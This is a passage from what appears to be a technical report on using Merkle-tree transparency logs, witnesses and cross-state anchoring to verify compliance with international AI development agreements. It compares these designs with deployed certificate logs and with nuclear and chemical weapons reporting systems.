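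If rivals will not accept even padded figures, they could make the comparison in a mutually trusted data centre, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests for re-running small parts of a training run. The data centre would read all 5,760 checkpoints and report only whether any conflicted. But both sides would then have to trust its hardware, and Cankaya and colleagues designed their system to avoid that.

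Readers also reveal what interests them when they request proofs. The IETF specification warns that a browser fetching an inclusion proof from a log reveals to the log which website its user visited. Similarly, an inspector who asks A1 for a proof of record r6 reveals to the laboratory which run has attracted attention. The specification favors having the website supply the proof along with the certificate. A laboratory could likewise supply a proof with every record it declares, so that inspectors would never have to request a particular one.

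### States without a log

Some members of an agreement will have no AI laboratories and no reason to run a log. Suppose D is such a state.

With direct watching, D can either follow forty laboratories or rely on states that do. It would need permission from every laboratory's government, and each government might worry that D would share the data with a rival.

The hierarchy is easiest for D, which needs only the latest root checkpoint and the proofs for the records it wants to check. D can also serve as a witness.

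Cross-anchoring is harder because D has nowhere to file other states' checkpoints. It could keep copies, and if two of A's checkpoints conflicted, A's signatures would prove the fork no matter who held them. But A has no reason to believe D about when the checkpoints arrived, so D's copies cannot settle a dispute over dates. Maniatis and Baker suggest that clients register the records they depend on with several services, in the hope that at least one survives. D could ask B and C to log a hash of its archive each day. It could also start a log only for foreign checkpoints, which would grow by 240 entries a day if ten states reported hourly.

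In the mixed design, D can use the root log and ask one or two states to confirm what it says.

### When a custodian goes quiet

A state that stops sending national checkpoints is conspicuous within an hour, but a laboratory in A that stops sending its own is not, because A's aggregator keeps signing checkpoints with the other laboratories' entries and a witness of the root still receives its 24 checkpoints a day. If A's government made the laboratory stop, only somebody who reads the laboratory checkpoints will notice.

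A laboratory can also stop reporting without going silent. In Valsorda's thread, Ayer explained why his monitor raises an alarm when it cannot reach a log, but not when the log's checkpoint is old. An old checkpoint probably means that the log has stopped growing, since a malicious operator would put a new time on it, and then only gossip could help. With fixed sizes, a new time is not enough, because A1's log has to grow every ten minutes. A1 can still fill the log with dummies, which only inspections would reveal.

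The last entries before a shutdown are a particular risk. O'Brien (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, announced that Google's browser would stop relying on a certificate log that DigiCert, a certificate issuer, had switched off on 4 January. A week later DigiCert switched the log on again for about two hours to look something up. DigiCert had not cleared the queue before the shutdown, so the log signed a checkpoint with 1,780 additional entries, all dated 4 January. For seven days, browsers would have accepted the log's signed promises to include these entries, although no monitor could read them. DigiCert later brought the log back for several days so that monitors could catch up, but Google's own copy still missed the entries.

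In the same discussion, Ayer described how an attacker could use such a gap by submitting a false certificate just before an announced shutdown. In an AI agreement, a state that had announced its withdrawal for midnight could log a forbidden run at 11:58 p.m. It would have A1's signature to show that it registered the run in time, though no other state had seen the entry. One participant in the DigiCert discussion recommended that a log stop accepting entries, then keep running for as long as it normally takes to include one. On the timetable above, A's laboratories would stop taking records 2 hours and 10 minutes before the end, so that every record has time to reach the root log. A government that leaves in anger may ignore this rule, so the agreement should also treat any record without a full path by the deadline as unlogged.

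Planned closures can be uneventful. *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* (Roos, 2026) announced in May 2026 that DigiCert would switch off a group of old logs on 4 June. The company had frozen them and published their final checkpoints several weeks earlier. On its *Certificate Transparency* page, IPng Networks says it will support its test witness until a set date in December 2029 and promises a new key each year. The parties to an agreement could publish such dates for their witnesses and root log, along with each successor's key.

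### What survives if the root closes

An inspector who has kept a record with its full path can verify it without the agency. According to the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, witness signatures are meant to make inclusion proofs self-contained, so that readers can verify them offline. The three lists of hashes and the signed checkpoints remain valid after the agency closes, as long as the hash function and signature scheme stay secure and the inspector has the public keys.

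Anyone who has kept only the record must collect the lists. List 2 comes from A's aggregator, which may still be running, and list 3 can come from any copy of the root log. Under *tlog mirror*, a specification for such copies, a mirror serves the log publicly and adds its own signature to the checkpoint. With ten states, the root log grows by 240 entries a day, or about 215 MB a year, so every member could keep a full copy. Certificate logs are much larger. When Valsorda closed his, the archive exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 GB, so he had to distribute it as a torrent, which volunteers serve from their own machines.

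List 1 is the weak point in all four designs, because only A1 and those who have copied its hashes can produce it. If forty laboratories each log a million entries a day, their hashes take up about 1.3 GB a day. Few states would store that much for laboratories they consider harmless, and A may not let them copy the hashes.

Valsorda and Ayer disagreed about how much it matters whether a frozen log stays online. Valsorda thought it made little difference, since existing monitors could together vouch for the log's contents. Ayer pointed out that a new monitor could not check the contents for itself without downloading the archive. A state that joined an AI agreement after the root log had closed would be in the same position, and might have to take older members' word for the early years. This is another reason to keep several copies of the root log.

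The agency's signing key could also remain usable after the agency closes. Ayer's attack on certificates includes a second log that browsers retired because somebody stole its key. Browsers still accept the log's older signatures, so the thief can backdate a new one. Somebody who obtained the agency's key after it closed could likewise sign a root checkpoint dated years earlier, covering a version of A's records that suits them. If the genuine checkpoints are in the national logs, the forgery will conflict with them. Maniatis and Baker point out that a chain of hashes proves the order of events for as long as the hash function holds, but that this is useless once nobody can interpret its checkpoints or connect them to real dates. The national logs preserve that connection in the mixed design, while in the hierarchy it depends on whether the members or witnesses kept their copies and whether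 others believe them.

The hierarchy stops working for new records on the day the root closes. A could then start two branches that both properly continue its last checkpoint in the root log, with no common log above them. In the mixed design, the states would keep exchanging checkpoints and lose only the agency as a possible honest partner.

### The best case for each

Direct watching suits an agreement with few laboratories in which the states trust neither an agency nor each other's national bodies. It is also the fastest design, detecting a fork within 20 minutes, while the others may take an hour or two to expose a cheating government. This difference could matter for automated research. Direct watching is the right choice if every state can rely on at least one other honest watcher and the laboratories' governments accept so many foreign readers.

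The hierarchy is better for a large agreement in which most members have neither laboratories nor the staff to read thousands of checkpoints a day. They can follow the root log with 70 kB of data a day and leave the rest to the agency. This is reasonable if they trust the agency not to help any member cheat, or if enough of them sign its checkpoints. Members who fear a bloc of states more than the agency have another reason to choose the hierarchy.

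Cross-anchoring is the natural choice for two rivals who cannot agree on a neutral body. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances in AI. Verification is central to it because the parties do not trust each other. If just those two governments checked each other's logs, each would need to trust only its own officials. If a third state joined, the design would depend on no two of the three colluding. That may be hard to accept if the third is an ally of one of the rivals.

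The mixed design requires the weakest assumption. A state only has to believe that one other party, either the agency or another member, will stay honest, and it doesn't have to know in advance which. That suits an agreement that begins with two rivals, later adds their allies and neutral states, and has to outlast any one agency. The drawback is that the members must still agree on an agency, and must keep exchanging checkpoints with each other even when the agency seems to make this unnecessary. Someone besides the agency must also keep reading the laboratory checkpoints, 5,760 of them a day.

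## What deployed logs and hash hierarchies show

Companies and volunteers already run most of the parts that the four designs use: layered trees, anchors in ledgers that no single operator controls, outside witnesses, and readers who compare roots. Some of these systems have run long enough to have had failures.

### A hierarchy that closes every second

Guardtime, an Estonian company, runs a time-stamping service built on layered Merkle trees. *Keyless Signatures' Infrastructure* (Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja, 2013) described the service after five years of operation. A customer submits a document's hash and receives a signature token, a list of hashes proving that the document existed in a particular second.

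1. A gateway, usually on the customer's premises, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes that arrive in a short round and sends only the root upwards.
2. Servers called aggregators, in the layers above, do the same with the roots they receive. There are four layers in all, counting the gateways.
3. A core cluster, spread over several European jurisdictions, combines the results into one root for that second. It adds this root to the calendar, a tree that gains one leaf per second and never closes.
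4. The answer travels back down, and each layer attaches the hashes that lead from its own tree to the one above.

The path through the layers has a fixed length of 50 hashes, or 1.6 kB at 32 bytes each. This allows up to 2^50 documents a second, about 10^15. Even a calendar covering every second of a century adds only about 32 more hashes.

Every customer and every server has a reserved place in the tree above it, as in a one-slot log, so a token shows which servers handled the request. Each server also sends the same amount of data upwards whether it is busy or idle. According to Buldas and colleagues, this isolates customers from each other, helps against attempts to flood the servers, and hides how much anyone uses the service. Rival states would want to hide their usage, and Guardtime's experience suggests that sending constant traffic is a practical way to do it.

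The measurements also support the advice that each custodian should sign just before the one above. When Guardtime expanded to Japan, its engineers measured how long messages took between layers and started each layer's round that much later than the one below. Most of the remaining delay came from the round trip between Japan and Europe, which took about 270 milliseconds. The servers' clocks differed by less than 4 milliseconds, and the core needed 48 milliseconds to agree on a root. Custodians who sign once an hour could keep to a timetable far more easily.

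Guardtime stores less than the three-level hierarchy would. It archives the calendar, but the roots of the lower trees are kept only in customers' tokens, so nobody can later look up what an aggregator received in a given second. If laboratory A1 had R8 stamped at ten o'clock and R8′ at eleven, both tokens would verify, and a monitor would have no list in which to find R8′.

Guardtime can easily duplicate its servers because the lower trees are temporary. A server sends each request to a whole cluster in the layer above and takes the first valid reply. If two servers are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, at least one is available 99.99% of the time. They may build slightly different trees, but this is harmless because each tree serves only one round. A national aggregator could not duplicate its servers as easily. If two of them added the same laboratory checkpoints in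 a different order, they would sign different roots for the same log size, accidentally forking the national log.

Guardtime periodically publishes the calendar's root in newspapers or other "widely witnessed media", as Buldas and colleagues call them, to guard against tampering. An earlier time-stamping service bought advertisements in the *New York Times* for the same purpose. After publication, a customer can extend a token with the hashes that lead to the root. Anyone with a copy of the newspaper can then check the token without Guardtime's servers, and the proof remains valid even if somebody later steals a signing key.

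An international agency could likewise publish the hash of its root log in a newspaper. The hash takes 64 characters in the usual notation. Someone who stole the agency's key after it closed could not alter the old newspapers held in libraries around the world. To fork the log, the agency would have to print different hashes in two editions and keep their readers from ever comparing them.

The drawback is that customers depend on one company's servers between publications. *Blockchain-based publishing layer for the Keyless Signing Infrastructure*, which proposes a blockchain as an additional place to publish, gives monthly publication as an example. So although Guardtime's hierarchy has many levels, one company apparently controls all of those above the gateways.

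### Who checks the key directories

Apple keeps the encryption keys for iMessage in a log-backed directory modeled on CONIKS. According to Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*, the log receives more than two billion entries a week. One of the largest certificate logs, Google's Xenon 2023, had collected about two billion entries in four years.

Users' own devices do much of the checking. The Messages app verifies that a key is in the directory, that the service has kept its signed promise to enter new keys within 48 hours, and that the most important logs have only grown. It also puts log hashes into the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages, so that devices with different versions of the log can detect the difference. This is gossip through the custodian's own channel, which Kucherenko and colleagues later analysed. Governments could do the same with little effort by adding the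 latest root checkpoint to every encrypted message they exchange.

Apple also writes the software that does the comparison, so its users must trust Apple not to switch the check off. An inspector from state B should use software that B wrote or at least examined. Apple acknowledged that only outside auditors can find some kinds of inconsistency, but it launched with an internal auditing service (a replica, in Mih's terms) and promised details of public auditing for 2024.

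The iMessage post mentions several logs and several trees but does not explain whether a common tree sits above them. It therefore provides no evidence about the connection between a lower log and an upper one, where a cheating government would enter R8 and R8′ side by side.

Apple has a more open log for Private Cloud Compute, the data-centre service for its larger AI models introduced in *Private Cloud Compute*. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists tools that let outside researchers verify the log's consistency, download the software behind each release and run it on a Mac. These researchers can examine what an entry stands for, which a foreign monitor of a laboratory log cannot do.

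Signal, another messaging service, has its app require signatures from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits (Trail of Bits, 2026). All three must have endorsed the app's version of the log within the last seven days. Otherwise, automatic verification fails and the app warns the user. This is the unanimity rule that suits a small group of witnesses, with a grace period for auditors that are offline.

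The grace period delays detection of a split view. Trail of Bits notes that a fully malicious server could keep one up for at most a week before warnings appear. An inspection may well be over by then, so an agreement should set a grace period shorter than the time its inspectors have to reach a conclusion.

Trail of Bits wrote its auditor from the specification instead of running Signal's published reference program, so a fault in that program would not necessarily affect the auditor. Good auditors are scarce, however, and Cloudflare also audits WhatsApp's key directory.

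### Anchors in public ledgers

OpenTimestamps is a free service that uses Bitcoin's public ledger to date documents. Todd describes how it works in *opentimestamps announcement*. A user's program sends a file's hash to two public servers, called calendars, which combine many hashes before writing to the ledger. Confirmation takes a few hours. To verify the timestamp, the user needs the Bitcoin software but not the full history of the ledger.

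Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes the largest demonstration. Todd combined the hashes of 750 million Internet Archive files into one Merkle tree and put the root into a single Bitcoin transaction. The path from any file to that root is at most 30 hashes long, or under 1 kB.

Guardtime had for years offered similar protection against unnoticed changes to archived data when the article claimed that this was possible for the first time in history. The timestamp proves only that a file existed in its present form when Todd made the tree, so the Archive could have altered it the day before. Like Guardtime's service, OpenTimestamps would date both R8 and R8′ without detecting the conflict. Unlike Catena, it uses Bitcoin as a record-all log.

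The article put the energy needed to rewrite a day of Bitcoin's history at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Any state could afford that, so the article's cost estimates need care when the adversary is a government. The real obstacle was having to outpace all the other miners, who kept extending the genuine history.

Sigstore, a public service for signing software, records signatures in a log called Rekor. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* (Zhou, 2024) presents an experimental witness for Rekor, built as a program on Scroll, a blockchain that Zhou estimated to be 20 to 100 times cheaper than Ethereum. The witness accepts a new Rekor checkpoint only if it comes with Sigstore's signature and a consistency proof from the previous checkpoint. Scroll then sends Ethereum a hash of its whole state, with a zero-knowledge proof that it processed its transactions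 correctly.

Rekor, Scroll and Ethereum form a working nested hierarchy with a checking log in the middle. To verify a Rekor entry, a reader starts from the state hash that Ethereum's participants agree on and follows proofs down to Scroll's state, then to the Rekor checkpoint, then to the entry. Untrusted servers can supply these proofs, because a false one would not match the hash it is checked against.

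Zhou objected that an attacker who controls a reader's network can block every honest ordinary witness, and that a government can compel several witnesses at once. The blockchain protects better against compulsion than against blocking, since an attacker who can block witnesses can also block Ethereum, although the reader would probably be left with an outdated state and not a forged one. In August 2024, Ethereum had 1,060,822 validators, the participants who confirm its transactions, but the number of independent parties was much smaller because one operator can run many validators.

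Two rivals who cannot agree on an agency might accept a ledger that neither controls. They would still have to trust the program's code, and anyone who can replace that code would become a custodian. Zhou also largely accepts Sigstore's arguments against blockchains, including their fees and complexity.

### Fifteen witnesses that count as one

Public witnessing started with OmniWitness, software by the TrustFabric team that several participants ran. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, it followed half a dozen logs, including Sigstore's, Sigsum's and the database that protects packages for the Go programming language. Upkeep was difficult because every witness needed an update whenever a log was added or the software changed. Treaty witnesses that watched laboratory logs directly would have the same problem whenever a laboratory opened a new log.

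The successor is the ArmoredWitness, a small plug-in device with open hardware and software. TrustFabric publishes the device's firmware in a separate transparency log, so outsiders can check what the devices run. Fifteen trusted custodians around the world have one. TrustFabric operates the network, and transparency.dev counts it as the only "reputational unit" behind all fifteen devices and wants more such units.

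Valsorda's *Modern Transparency Logs* uses the same term for what a reader should count when requiring signatures from some number of witnesses. He also says that gossip does not protect against a compromised system, and that the witness network is the part of a transparency system that nobody can build alone.

If fifteen witness devices get their firmware from one source, a single update can raise the number of dishonest witnesses in the formula from zero to fifteen. The firmware log would preserve evidence of the update, but perhaps only after the devices had signed two versions of the same log. An agreement that gave the same device to fifteen neutral states would have this weakness too. It would be safer for each state to write its own witness from the public specification, as Trail of Bits did with its auditor.

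### What each cosigner vouches for

The IETF draft on Merkle Tree Certificates would introduce witnesses for the certificates used in ordinary web browsing. At present, a company that issues certificates signs each one, and others run the logs that record them. Under the draft, issuers would keep their own logs, certify a website by entering it there, and then collect signatures from outside parties called cosigners. An AI laboratory would be in a similar position because it also makes the records and keeps the log.

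The draft distinguishes several kinds of cosigner.

| Cosigner | What its signature covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer | It certified every entry | Whether others see the same log |
| Witness | The log has only grown since it last signed | Whether anyone can read the entries |
| Mirror | The log has only grown, and the mirror has a copy | Whether the entries are true |

Browsers would decide which signatures to require. The draft recommends the issuer's signature plus enough others to ensure there is only one version of the log. It also warns that an issuer can keep one consistent log but refuse to publish some entries. Witnesses would keep signing because every consistency proof would still hold. Requiring signatures from mirrors prevents this. Without that requirement, browsers can reject a range of positions in the log without knowing what it contains. An agreement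 could similarly treat entries that a state refuses to show as undeclared runs, and send inspectors.

A browser may require a signature from a cosigner that the issuer has no contact with. If that cosigner accepts requests from the public, the website can get the signature itself. Similarly, in the treaty case, if C trusts only a witness that A's government ignores, C could submit A's checkpoint and a consistency proof to that witness, as long as C can obtain both.

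The draft also lets browsers receive trusted hashes in advance. For an issuer whose certificates last a week, a browser that stores hashes for each hour needs at most 336 of them, less than 11 kB. A certificate then needs a proof of about 736 bytes and no signatures. Inspectors could load the root log's hashes over a network they trust before leaving home. At a site in A, they could then check any record those hashes covered, whatever A did to their connection.

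Other parts of the draft depend on certificates expiring. An issuer may stop serving old entries, and a browser that begins to trust an issuer should reject everything before the oldest certificate still in use. A trained model does not expire, so a state that joined an AI agreement late would still want the early entries.

These details come from the draft's March 2026 revision. The working group's page, IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures*, shows six later revisions, so some details may change.

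### One flipped bit

Certificate logs operate under strict public rules. Apple, for example, requires the logs in its program to be available 99% of the time and to add each certificate within 24 hours of promising to do so. A log must never present conflicting views of its tree at different times or to different parties.

A log can be damaged without anyone cheating, as happened to Yeti 2022, a Certificate Transparency log run by DigiCert. At the end of June 2021, Andrew Ayer reported on the Certificate Transparency mailing list that a root the log had signed did not match its entries. The mismatch came from one flipped bit in the hash of a single entry, probably caused by a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. DigiCert could not repair the log, so it stopped accepting new entries and opened a successor.

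Ayer's monitor could find the fault because it downloads the certificates and recalculates the root hash. A witness would not have detected it, since a log with one wrong hash can keep growing and pass every consistency check.

In a laboratory log, such a fault could stay hidden for years. Suppose a memory error flips one bit of h3 before laboratory A1 stores it. Foreign monitors receive only the hashes, not the records, and the root they calculate from the damaged hash matches the signed one. The fault appears only when an inspector asks for r3 and finds that it does not produce the hash in the log, just as if A1 had replaced the record.

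An inspector can tell these cases apart. If A1 had substituted a different record, about half of the 256 bits of its hash would differ from the logged hash. Nobody can in practice find a second record whose hash differs by only one bit, so a one-bit mismatch is strong evidence of an innocent fault. An agreement could safely accept such a record.

A1 should leave the damaged hash where it is, declare position 3 void and enter r3 again at the end, much as browsers under the IETF draft can reject a single position and keep the rest of the log. Every root A1 has signed since the error depends on the wrong hash, so a tree with the correct hash restored would not extend any of those checkpoints. A checking aggregator would treat the correction as a fork, even though the laboratory was honestly fixing a mistake, and A1's records would stop reaching the root log.

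### Readmitting an honest laboratory

A checking aggregator will also refuse a log that a laboratory has restored from an old backup. This problem is harder to fix because the laboratory has lost entries that its signed checkpoints cover.

The easiest remedy is a copy held by somebody else. If B's monitor has all of A1's hashes, A1 can fetch the missing ones, recalculate the root and compare it with the last checkpoint it signed. If they match, the log can continue, though A1 may still have lost the records behind those hashes. Copies held by a rival also protect the laboratory, which may make governments more willing to allow them.

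If no copy exists, the agreement needs a procedure for starting again.

1. A1 reports the fault within a fixed time, perhaps a day, and stops signing checkpoints for the old log.
2. The national body enters the last checkpoint it accepted, the one it refused and the failed proof in the aggregator, so that other states can examine the same evidence.
3. A1 opens a new log whose first entry is the last accepted checkpoint of the old one. The aggregator refuses a replacement log without this link.
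4. A1 enters again every record from the lost period that it still has. Inspectors who kept proofs from that period check that their records reappear.
5. The agency inspects the sites whose records A1 could not recover.

Without the last step, a laboratory could remove an embarrassing entry and blame a hardware fault. The agreement should also limit how often a laboratory may use the procedure before its explanations are no longer accepted. An automatic witness like Zhou's cannot make such judgments, so it would refuse the repaired log forever unless somebody had the power to reset the witness.

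The web recovered from the Yeti fault easily because, as the IETF draft notes, browser policies often require signed promises from two or more logs for each certificate. Browsers could stop relying on one log without making websites unreachable. An AI laboratory with a single log has no backup. It could also enter every record's hash in a second log, on separate machines and perhaps under the national body's control, which would take 32 bytes a record. If one log failed, the laboratory could keep sending records up the hierarchy through the other during the repair.

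### Operators with customers to lose

DigiCert and Ayer could discuss a flipped bit on a public mailing list because both wanted the log to work. If A's log had failed the same way during a crisis, B might have called it tampering, and A might have refused to let anyone examine the machines. Companies also depend on the readers of their logs. Valsorda's slides describe transparency as ultimately a matter of "reputation staking", and a browser maker that loses confidence in a certificate log can stop accepting it. States cannot drop a rival in a comparable way without leaving the agreement, and a government may decide that a hidden training run is worth the embarrassment of discovery.

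The faults described here were accidents. Operators may seldom fork their logs on purpose, or deliberate forks may have gone unnoticed because nobody compared the right two checkpoints. These systems therefore show that the hashing works at scale and that monitors notice damage, but they provide little evidence of how often a determined government would succeed in forking a log undetected.

Zhou's question about a government that compels several witnesses at once also applies to Signal. Signal's three auditors belong to separate organisations with separate reputations, which is a sensible precaution against a dishonest company. But all three organisations are American, so if the United States were under suspicion, its rivals would have to count them as one witness.

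## How nuclear and chemical records pass from states to international agencies

Governments that distrust each other have sent records to international agencies for more than fifty years, almost always without hashes. Two of these reporting systems have three levels, as the AI record hierarchy does. In nuclear safeguards, plant operators report to their government, which reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report to a national authority, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

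### One shipment of uranium

Suppose a factory in state A sends 20 tonnes of reactor fuel to a power plant in state B. Neither state has nuclear weapons, and each has signed an agreement based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. This model covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities and has a rule for each step of the shipment.

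1. The factory enters the shipment in its accounts, batch by batch. Paragraphs 51 to 58 prescribe these records. The factory keeps separate accounts for each material balance area, a place where staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays.
2. The factory reports the shipment to A's national authority. Paragraph 7 requires every state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material.
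3. The authority sends the IAEA an inventory change report, which lists the batches as a foreign shipment. Paragraph 63 allows 30 days from the end of the month, so the IAEA may learn of a change up to two months late. For a shipment this large, paragraph 92 also requires advance notice.
4. The plant in B enters the fuel in its own accounts, and B's authority reports a foreign receipt. Under paragraph 91, B becomes responsible for the fuel no later than its arrival.
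5. The IAEA compares A's report with B's.
6. When the plant next takes stock, B's authority sends the IAEA a list of what the plant found and a balance of the changes since the last count. Inspectors can then count and measure the material themselves, under paragraphs 70 to 89.

The fifth step works because two parties under different governments report the same event. A cannot hide the shipment from the IAEA unless B also hides the receipt. The sixth step checks the accounts against the material itself. If the plant's store held 30 tonnes at the last count and has since received 20 and sent 15 to the reactor, the inspectors should find 35.

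The IAEA relies only partly on the state's system. Under paragraph 7, it must verify that system's findings, and its checks must include independent measurements.

The IAEA corresponds to the root log in this system, but it holds the records themselves and keeps them confidential. State C cannot read State A's report or check that the IAEA still has the version A sent. Other states therefore depend on a single custodian without witnesses, and they accept this partly because they jointly govern the IAEA.

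Nuclear reporting duties are weakest for the states that matter most to an AI agreement. According to *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014), states with comprehensive safeguards agreements must declare their shipments and receipts within set times, while nuclear-weapon states do so voluntarily. The UK government (2018) accepted safeguards in its own agreement "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". The United States and China are both nuclear-weapon states, so neither has accepted the nuclear obligations that it would want to impose on the other's AI laboratories.

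### Euratom and ABACC

Some states have a regional body between their national authority and the IAEA. In February 1972, Finland became the first state to bring a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force. When it joined the European Union in 1995, it replaced that agreement with the collective one of Euratom, the European nuclear community. According to the Stimson Center's 2020 report on a Finnish prototype, plant operators report directly to the European Commission, which acts for Euratom. Finland's radiation authority, STUK, also collects and reviews the operators' data and submits declarations to both the Commission and the IAEA. The Commission and the IAEA have independent mandates to verify Finland's activities.

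Argentina and Brazil were rivals whose nuclear programmes had been largely outside international inspection. In 1991 they created a regional body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. The two states and ABACC brought in the IAEA through a further agreement among all four parties.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who inspects | What the IAEA does itself |
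|---|---|---|---|
| No regional body | Operator to state, state to IAEA | State and IAEA | Verifies the state's findings with its own measurements |
| Euratom (Finland) | Operator to Commission and to STUK, which both deal with the IAEA | STUK, Commission and IAEA | Verifies under its own mandate |
| ABACC | Operator to state, state to ABACC, ABACC to IAEA | Each country's nationals in the other country, and IAEA | Takes account of ABACC's work but draws its own conclusions |

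The IAEA does not simply accept the word of Euratom or ABACC. Euratom also gives outsiders a custodian that no single member government controls, which an extra national log could not do. ABACC resembles the mixed design. If Argentina and Brazil agreed to overlook each other's secret work, the IAEA would still look for it.

Reporting to more agencies does not help much if they never compare what they receive. The Stimson Center notes that STUK, the Commission and the IAEA do not compare the nuclear material balances in their databases, so errors may go unnoticed for long periods. An operator that sent one set of figures to STUK and another to the Commission would in effect have forked its accounts. The two agencies would not discover this from their records, though inspectors might by measuring the material.

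### Matching half a million transfers

The IAEA compares records of shipments with records of receipts, a process it calls transit matching. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow et al., 2016) reported that the IAEA receives reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, of which about 500,000 are domestic or foreign transfers. Its software matches about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones. Staff have to deal with the rest, which would be about 25,000 cases a year even if every transfer were domestic.

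The difference between 95% and 25% suggests that matching depends heavily on common rules. Both parties to a domestic transfer report through one authority, while a foreign transfer involves two authorities that may name batches differently or describe materials with different codes. Gilligan and colleagues conclude that inaccurate reports delay matching more than late ones do. At a meeting in Tennessee in February 2016, officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, Euratom and the IAEA worked through typical cases. In one, a fictional state reports an export to a plant that has already closed. In another, a ship breaks down and returns to port after the state has reported the export.

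Transfers that involve nuclear-weapon states are especially hard to match, because one state may volunteer a report while the other does not, or the report may lack data that other states have to supply. Some transfers stay unmatched for years or decades. Gilligan and colleagues suggest that the IAEA publish the number of unmatched transfers by country to encourage governments to resolve them.

The main advice to the receiving plant is to report the shipper's batch name and weights, then submit a correction if its own measurements differ. A match between the two reports therefore shows only that they concern the same shipment. The independent evidence is whether the receiver later submits a correction, so the IAEA has to make sure that receivers weigh what arrives.

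### Why chemical declarations seldom agree

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, and Schedules 2 and 3 mostly cover chemicals with large civilian uses. Companies report their annual trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to their national authority, which adds up the figures by chemical and country. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Each state declares its totals to the OPCW, which compares the exporter's figure with the importer's.

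In its report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 807 transfers above the declaration threshold for 2023. Of these, 567, or 70%, showed discrepancies, and 89 states were involved. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) gives 75% for the same year, a figure the OPCW supplied in January 2025. The paper's figures for earlier years range from 66% to 74%, so the high discrepancy rate is long-standing and is not falling.

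States declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and the sending and receiving states both declared 28 of them. These chemicals move in small amounts, and states must tell the OPCW about each transfer in advance. Matching individual, pre-announced transfers seems to work much better than matching yearly totals, though 29 transfers are few enough for officials to check by hand.

Vestergaard and colleagues asked national authorities why the totals disagree, and most of the answers were mundane:

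- clerks misplace decimal points or enter the wrong chemical number
- companies overlook a listed chemical in a mixture, such as a flame retardant for plastics
- states apply different thresholds and rounding rules
- companies in a customs union do not think of a sale to a neighbouring country as an export
- some companies report where the buyer's contract or payment was, instead of where the goods went
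- some authorities count export permits, including permits for shipments that the company later cancelled

The process is also slow. States declare a year's shipments in the first three months of the following year, and the OPCW tells them about discrepancies in the summer. An authority may not hear about a problem with a January 2023 shipment until the middle of 2024. Resolving it can take another year, because some requests have to go through embassies and some never get an answer. The convention does not explicitly require states to reconcile their figures.

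Matching also cannot find what nobody declares, as happened with part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. After OPCW experts questioned gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration, Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities and six chemical warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the experts had raised remained open. A transparency log would have made the amendments easy to prove, but it would not have revealed the undeclared facilities.

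### SLAFKA

Several groups have tried to improve these systems with a distributed ledger, an append-only record that several parties keep copies of and add to under common rules. The Stimson Center, STUK and the University of New South Wales began one such project in 2019 and launched its prototype, SLAFKA, in Helsinki in March 2020. The name combines "shared ledger" with SAFKA, Finland's existing nuclear database.

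SLAFKA has six fictional participants: two power companies, an underground repository for spent fuel, and a national, a regional and an international regulator. When one company ships a batch, the ledger marks it as in transit and notifies the recipient. The recipient can accept the batch only with its recorded weight and composition, and must enter any difference as a separate remeasurement, so shipment and receipt match automatically. The regulators see transactions as the companies make them, instead of waiting for monthly reports.

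The international regulator in SLAFKA sees slightly less than the national one because it cannot look up the exact measurement point where a batch is located. The team designed it this way to show that a regulator at the top of the hierarchy does not need the most access. For AI logs, this supports the idea that an agency could compare checkpoints without reading a laboratory's records.

The prototype showed that a ledger could produce the reports that Euratom and the IAEA require. The Stimson Center acknowledges that the prototype did not test what rivals would need most. All the companies were in one country, and the team did not design the system to be secure. Although the ledger had several copies, only the participant proposing a transaction checked whether it was valid, so in theory a company could have approved its own invalid entries.

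The team next planned to present SLAFKA to Euratom officials, but the pandemic prevented an in-person presentation. Finland could not adopt such a system alone, because Euratom's rules apply to its operators. *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards* (Yu, Putra and colleagues, 2021) described a related prototype that covered fuel supply between two states' accounting systems.

A separate prototype from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States addressed foreign transfers more directly. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes how it gave each pair of reports a score between 0 and 1, subtracting penalties for differences in weight, date and number of items. Pairs with mid-range scores counted as partial matches, and inspectors could see what had lowered the score. Frazar and colleagues list faster detection, better-informed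 inspections and more confidence in the IAEA's conclusions as possible benefits of their ledger. They say ordinary software could deliver the first two, and that only the third depends on a record nobody can secretly alter.

Their software could find a match only if each state's authority could read the other states' records, which Frazar and colleagues say would not be feasible in today's safeguards system.

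### MATCH

The Stimson Center started MATCH, short for Monitoring and Tracking Chemicals, with Canadian government funding in September 2021. The first version had five fictional states, six companies and four chemicals. The second, which ran from 2023 to 2025, had 49 chemicals and added a customs authority and a state outside the convention. Companies recorded each sale, and the platform flagged any difference between the buyer's and seller's records before they reached a national authority. To fix a mistake, a company added a corrected entry and left the original in place.

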